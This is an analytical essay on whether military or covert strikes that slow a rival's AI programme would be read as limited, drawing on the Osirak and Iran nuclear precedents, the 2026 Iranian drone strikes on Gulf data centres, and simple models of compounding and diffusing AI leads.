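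Later estimates were somewhat longer. In a Reuters report of May 2026, Slattery, Landay and Banco cited anonymous sources who said American agencies had previously expected Iran to need three to six months to build a bomb. After the bombing, the agencies raised this to between nine months and a year. The attack had therefore added about six months. A second war, which the United States and Israel began in February 2026, left the estimate unchanged. American forces had aimed mainly at conventional military targets, and Iran's enriched uranium was probably too deep underground for their bombs to reach.

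These estimates start from the day Iran decides to build a bomb. If Iran is not trying to build one, the likely date moves back a month with each month that passes. The Straits Times' *UN nuclear inspectors see no evidence Iran repaired US-bombed sites* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had seen no repairs at the bombed sites since June 2025. By then the enrichment plants had been out of action for 16 months, much longer than the six months in the intelligence estimates. But Iran was keeping inspectors out of most of its sites, so it may have been working in secret elsewhere.

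Iran's immediate military response to the American bombing was restrained. Iran gave notice before firing missiles at an American air base in Qatar, and a ceasefire followed the next day. Its political response has lasted much longer. According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, IAEA inspectors had visited Iranian facilities almost daily before the attacks. In November 2026 they still could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium.

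That month, Iran told the agency it would not discuss new inspections while the American president kept threatening to attack its nuclear sites, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. The Insider, a Russian news site, reported that Iran's Assembly of Experts, the clerics who choose the supreme leader, had urged the government to consider leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iran thus treated the June bombing as a clash that could end quickly but would not end the attackers' ambitions. The second war, eight months later, suggests Iran was right.

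### Why a late bomb is still a bomb

A state that wants a nuclear deterrent has a fixed goal, and the deterrent is worth nearly as much if it arrives late. China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964, 19 years after the United States. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the American government had seriously considered crippling the Chinese programme in the early 1960s. If it had done so and delayed the programme by three years, China would have tested the same kind of weapon in 1967, and that weapon would have threatened American cities just as much.

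The value of an AI system depends more on what the rival has when the system is finished. Suppose the target expects to build a system that can find most of the flaws in the attacker's military networks. If the attacker builds an equally good system six months earlier, it can repair those flaws before the target's system exists. The target still reaches the level it was aiming for, but that no longer gives it the same power. If progress compounds, the attacker may be several generations ahead by then.

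An AI race also differs in that the attacker keeps improving while the target rebuilds. Destroying Iraq's reactor did not help Israel build its own weapons any faster.

Even so, a delay of a few years can be decisive for a bomb programme if something else happens in the meantime. Reiter quotes Kenneth Pollack, a former member of the US National Security Council, who argued that the Osirak raid only delayed Saddam, but for long enough that he had no bomb in the 1991 Gulf War. Sanctions and inspections after that war prevented him from ever getting one. Reiter replies that Iraq would probably have had no bomb by 1991 anyway, because its scientists had not solved several weapon design problems. Still, a later use of force could make a temporary delay permanent, and an AI leader could exploit a temporary gap in the same way.

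### The attacks on Gulf data centres

Iran has attacked data centres, though not to slow anyone's AI. On 1 March 2026, early in the second war, Iranian drones struck sites belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Amazon said that two sites in the United Arab Emirates had been "directly struck" and that a drone landing nearby had damaged a third in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). The Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Banking, payment and delivery services across the region suffered outages.

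*Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports one of several reasons the Iranian side gave for the attacks. Iran's Fars News Agency claimed that the Bahrain strike was meant to reveal how such centres supported enemy military and intelligence work. The US military runs some of its computing on AWS, including Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence work, but it is not known whether the attacks affected any of this.

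On 2 April Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced strikes on an Oracle data centre in Dubai and an Amazon one in Bahrain. Their statement, quoted in bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026), presented the strikes as a response to the killing of Iranians. There is less evidence for this second round of strikes. According to Pattanaik's *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (2026), Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire at a company's site after an Iranian attack but did not name the company. A person familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the site was Amazon's. The trade publication Capacity reported that the Guards also named 18 companies they accused of helping to plan and monitor targets for American strikes.

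Iran said it attacked the data centres in retaliation and because of their alleged part in the war. It hit commercial cloud facilities, far from the laboratories where American companies develop their leading models. Iran is also not a close competitor in AI, and the United States was already at war with it. The attacks are therefore weak evidence of how a major AI power would react to a slowing strike in peacetime.

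The strikes on Amazon's data centres are better evidence of how long the damage can last. In April an attack disrupted a second group of data centres in Bahrain and took Amazon's whole Bahrain region offline. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reports that in September Amazon gave up on recovering data held only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three UAE zones. Amazon planned its next announcement about Bahrain for early 2027, so those centres will have been out of service for most of a year by then. But most customers had already moved their work to other regions. A target with spare data centres elsewhere could similarly lose a building for a year but lose much less research time.

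A more relevant case may yet occur, because the Guards have threatened a data centre that the Emirati company G42 is planning as part of the Stargate project. It would be one of the largest AI sites in the world. The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports that the UAE is revising its plans for a major AI data-centre project and may spread out the buildings or put some underground.

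### Who is ahead after the strike

In an AI race, the first step is to work out which state is ahead once the target resumes progress. The table's three examples assume that both states' capability doubles every three months, the strike stops the target's progress completely, and neither state copies the other.

| Attacker | Target's position before | Delay | Target's position after | Attacker's capability relative to the target's, before and after |
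|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower | 9 months ahead | 4 months | 5 months ahead | 0.13, then 0.31 |
| Follower | 4 months ahead | 6 months | 2 months behind | 0.40, then 1.6 |
| Leader | 4 months behind | 4 months | 8 months behind | 2.5, then 6.3 |

A leader that loses four months of a nine-month lead is still five months ahead. The lost months were valuable, but compounding still favours the leader. If capability later doubles every month, the remaining five months will make the leader 32 times as capable as the attacker.

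If a strike delays a target with a four-month lead by six months, the attacker ends up two months ahead. Whatever the target believed about the value of its own lead then applies to the attacker's lead.

Neither side can be sure in advance which of these cases it is in, because repairs may take longer than the attacker planned. The target's lead may also differ between fields. Suppose it is four months in general ability and seven in hacking. A five-month delay would then put the attacker a month ahead in general ability but still two months behind in hacking. The target can inspect the damage, so it will probably know the length of the delay sooner than the attacker does. It may be less certain how far ahead it was before the strike.

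If the leader strikes the follower, the order stays the same and the gap widens. What happens next depends on whether diffusion or compounding is stronger. In the earlier example of copying, the follower normally stays four capability points behind. A four-month stop would double that gap to eight points, but copying would bring it back to 4.3 within two years, so the strike would have almost no lasting effect.

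Now suppose compounding is stronger and the whole gap grows by a tenth each month. A year after resuming, the follower is 25 points behind. Without the strike it would have been 13 points behind and still losing ground. A gap growing at that rate doubles in about seven months, so the strike has brought the follower's decline forward by about that long. A follower that accepts premises 1 to 3 would therefore have expected permanent inferiority even without the attack. Losing those seven months could still be decisive if the follower would have used them to automate its own research, protect its nuclear forces or negotiate limits on the leader's programme.

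If the attacker paused its own programme for as long as the strike delayed the target's, the two states would resume with the same time lead between them as before.

### How soon acceleration begins

Unless the rival copies the leader's advances, a three-month delay imposed years before AI research sustains its own acceleration will still be a three-month delay when progress becomes very fast. An early strike is less dangerous than a later one only because it leaves more time for those advances to spread.

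Suppose two programmes are level when a strike stops one of them for four months, and copying then removes a tenth of the remaining delay each month. Suppose also that once acceleration begins, capability doubles every month. If acceleration begins two years after the target resumes, the delay has shrunk to about ten days, and the attacker is only 1.25 times as capable as the target. If it begins after three months, the target is still 2.9 months behind, and the attacker is about 7.5 times as capable.

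Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI research does not yet sustain its own acceleration. Jack Clark forecasts a 60% chance that AI could build its own successor by the end of 2028. On that timeline, a target would have about two years to recover from a strike made now. That might be enough if copying continued at its peacetime pace, but the attacker could slow this by cutting off chip sales and access to its models. If copying removed only 2% of the remaining delay each month, the target would still be two and a half months behind after two years. Someone who believes AI leads compound could then read an early strike as limited only if the attacker left those channels open.

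### Whether the attacker can strike again

A single strike may do the same damage as the first in a series. In the example of a leader nine months ahead, one four-month delay cuts the lead to five months, a second cuts it to one, and a third puts the attacker three months ahead. The target may therefore accept that the first strike had a limited effect and still respond as if it had lost its lead, because it expects two more strikes.

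If the leader strikes repeatedly, the pauses add up to a lasting slowdown. A follower that loses four months of work every year falls another four months behind each year, not counting anything it gains by copying.

Experience with nuclear sites suggests that repeated air strikes become less effective. The thesis *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* concludes that Israel gained a one-time benefit, because later attackers would know less about their targets, which would be dispersed and hardened. According to Reiter, the Soviet KGB taught Iraq to disguise and scatter its facilities, and to build walls that would blow away in an explosion so the rest of the building could be repaired quickly.

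This can be enough to keep a series of strikes limited. If the first strike delays the nine-month leader by four months, and each later strike delays it by half as much as the one before, the total delay never exceeds eight months. The leader therefore stays ahead however often the follower attacks. Secret sabotage may not weaken like this, since the target cannot protect itself against a method it has not discovered.

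Hiding and hardening also make a programme harder to watch. Barnett and Scher think a balance based on threats of sabotage needs laboratories secure enough to keep terrorists out, but open enough for rival states to see their progress and interfere with it. A strike could destroy that balance by leading the target to hide its work. The bombing of Iran similarly caused inspectors to lose track of the uranium that most worried the attackers. An attacker that can no longer see what it is trying to delay may decide to strike again on weaker evidence.

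### Other laboratories and other states

Osirak was a single reactor, but a leading AI power may have several laboratories of similar quality. If a strike stops the best one for six months and the second-best is two months behind it, the strike delays the country's most advanced AI by only two months. An attacker that wants a longer delay must hit several laboratories at once, or the power stations and chip supplies they all depend on. The target would find it harder to see that broader attack as a warning about one dangerous project.

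Third states also limit what an attacker can gain. Suppose A and B are level and C is five months behind them. If A stops B's programme for six months, B falls a month behind C. But A is still only five months ahead of C, and if that lead is too small to dominate C, A cannot dominate the world. If B retaliates by stopping A's programme for six months, C ends up a month ahead of both.

C could also help B recover. If C is only one month behind A and willing to sell access to its models, B can use AI almost as good as A's while it rebuilds. This works only if C has spare computing power and is not A's ally. At present it is hard to name a country other than the United States and China that could do this, so a target in either country should not rely on it.

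### Whether the target trusts its nuclear deterrent

Saddam Hussein responded to the Osirak raid by seeking a deterrent, and some Iranian clerics now urge their government to reconsider its position on seeking one. A nuclear-armed target already has a deterrent. If it agrees with Fearon that its nuclear weapons will continue to protect it from conquest, it can expect to keep its independence even if it wrongly reads the strike as limited.

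The earlier calculation treated permanent inferiority as 50 times as bad as a recoverable delay, so a one-in-five chance of it made the expected harm 10.8 times that of a recoverable delay. If the target's nuclear forces rule out the worst outcomes, permanent inferiority might be only five times as bad. The expected harm would then fall to 1.8 times that of a recoverable delay, and the target's leaders could wait for better evidence of what the attacker wants.

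A state can be confident in its nuclear deterrent and still find a slowing strike hard to punish. In their edited collection, Kreps and colleagues expect that making credible threats against limited or deniable attacks will be a central difficulty. A nuclear-armed target could therefore read each act of covert sabotage as limited but the whole campaign as a threat to its standing.

A target that doubts its deterrent has more reason to hurry, especially if the delay holds up countermeasures that would protect its nuclear forces.

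### Whether a believer in compounding can read a strike as limited

Someone who accepts premises 1 to 3 might say that no slowing strike can be limited, and that one only seems limited until its consequences appear. On this view, the delayed side stays the same number of months behind for ever. As progress speeds up, each month contains more doublings, so even a week's delay will eventually amount to an enormous difference in capability, whatever the attacker's motives. The target can't safely wait to see what happens, because most of the widening comes at the end, when it may be too late to respond.

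This argument applies even if the attacker gives a clear warning, chooses a method low on the escalation ladder and kills nobody, all of which might reassure the target. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend placing AI facilities far from cities, which would make a strike less deadly and might stop a conflict from spreading. But the target would lose just as many months as it would if the facilities were near a city.

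The argument fails when a strike by the follower leaves the leader ahead. The delay is still permanent, but the lasting gap favours the leader. Stronger compounding makes this more certain, because the leader's remaining lead then helps it more. The leader may still resent the loss and fear another attack, but it cannot conclude from premises 1 to 3 that this strike has made the follower dominant.

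The claim about a week's delay also depends on doubling times becoming very short. If capability can never double in less than three months, it grows by at most about 5% in a week. If it can double every day, which is close to Forethought's rough theoretical limit, it grows by a factor of 128 in the same week. Someone can believe that progress speeds up without believing that it will reach that pace.

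The argument also fails if diffusion is strong enough. A Chinese official might be convinced that AI will soon do most AI research, but also expect Chinese laboratories to copy each American advance within weeks. This official accepts premise 1 but rejects premise 2, and would see a four-month delay as harmful but recoverable, provided that the attacker has not also blocked the means of copying.

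None of these answers helps a follower that is struck shortly before it automates its own research, by a leader about to do the same. If the leader also blocks the follower's access to chips and models, and can strike again whenever work resumes, anyone who believes that leads compound has good reason to expect the follower to stay behind permanently. This holds even though the leader may sincerely want a delay of only a few months. The follower could still describe the attack's aim as limited, but it would be foolish to assume that the effect will be. If it also doubts its nuclear deterrent, it has strong reason to resist.

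A strike with limited effects can still look as if its aims are unlimited. Iran's experience suggests that the attacker's conduct afterwards matters most. Public threats of further bombing have given Iran a reason to keep inspectors out, and each month without inspections gives the attackers a reason to suspect Iran. If an attacker that struck a rival's AI project wanted the strike to be seen as limited, it would have to stop after one strike and leave the target free to buy replacement chips. Mueller lists transparency and technology-sharing agreements among the ways to persuade a rival not to attack, and an attacker could offer both to its target. Access to a better model would help more than a promise, because the target could use it immediately to recover some of the lost time.

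In the present rivalry, an American government could more easily see a slowing strike as limited than a Chinese government could. Kyle Chan testified that China's best models were several months or more behind those of the United States. If the lead is six months and China imposes a two-month delay, the United States is still four months ahead, and its leaders could treat the attack as limited even if they expected progress to compound. An American strike on China would widen the existing lead.

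Jacob Stokes also considers a surprise breakthrough that puts China ahead. If China were two months ahead and an American strike delayed it by six, the United States would lead by four months, twice the lead that had alarmed it. To restore equality, the United States would have to delay China by exactly two months, and the nuclear precedents suggest such precision is unlikely. Experts still disagree about whether the raid on Osirak delayed Iraq by many years or not at all.
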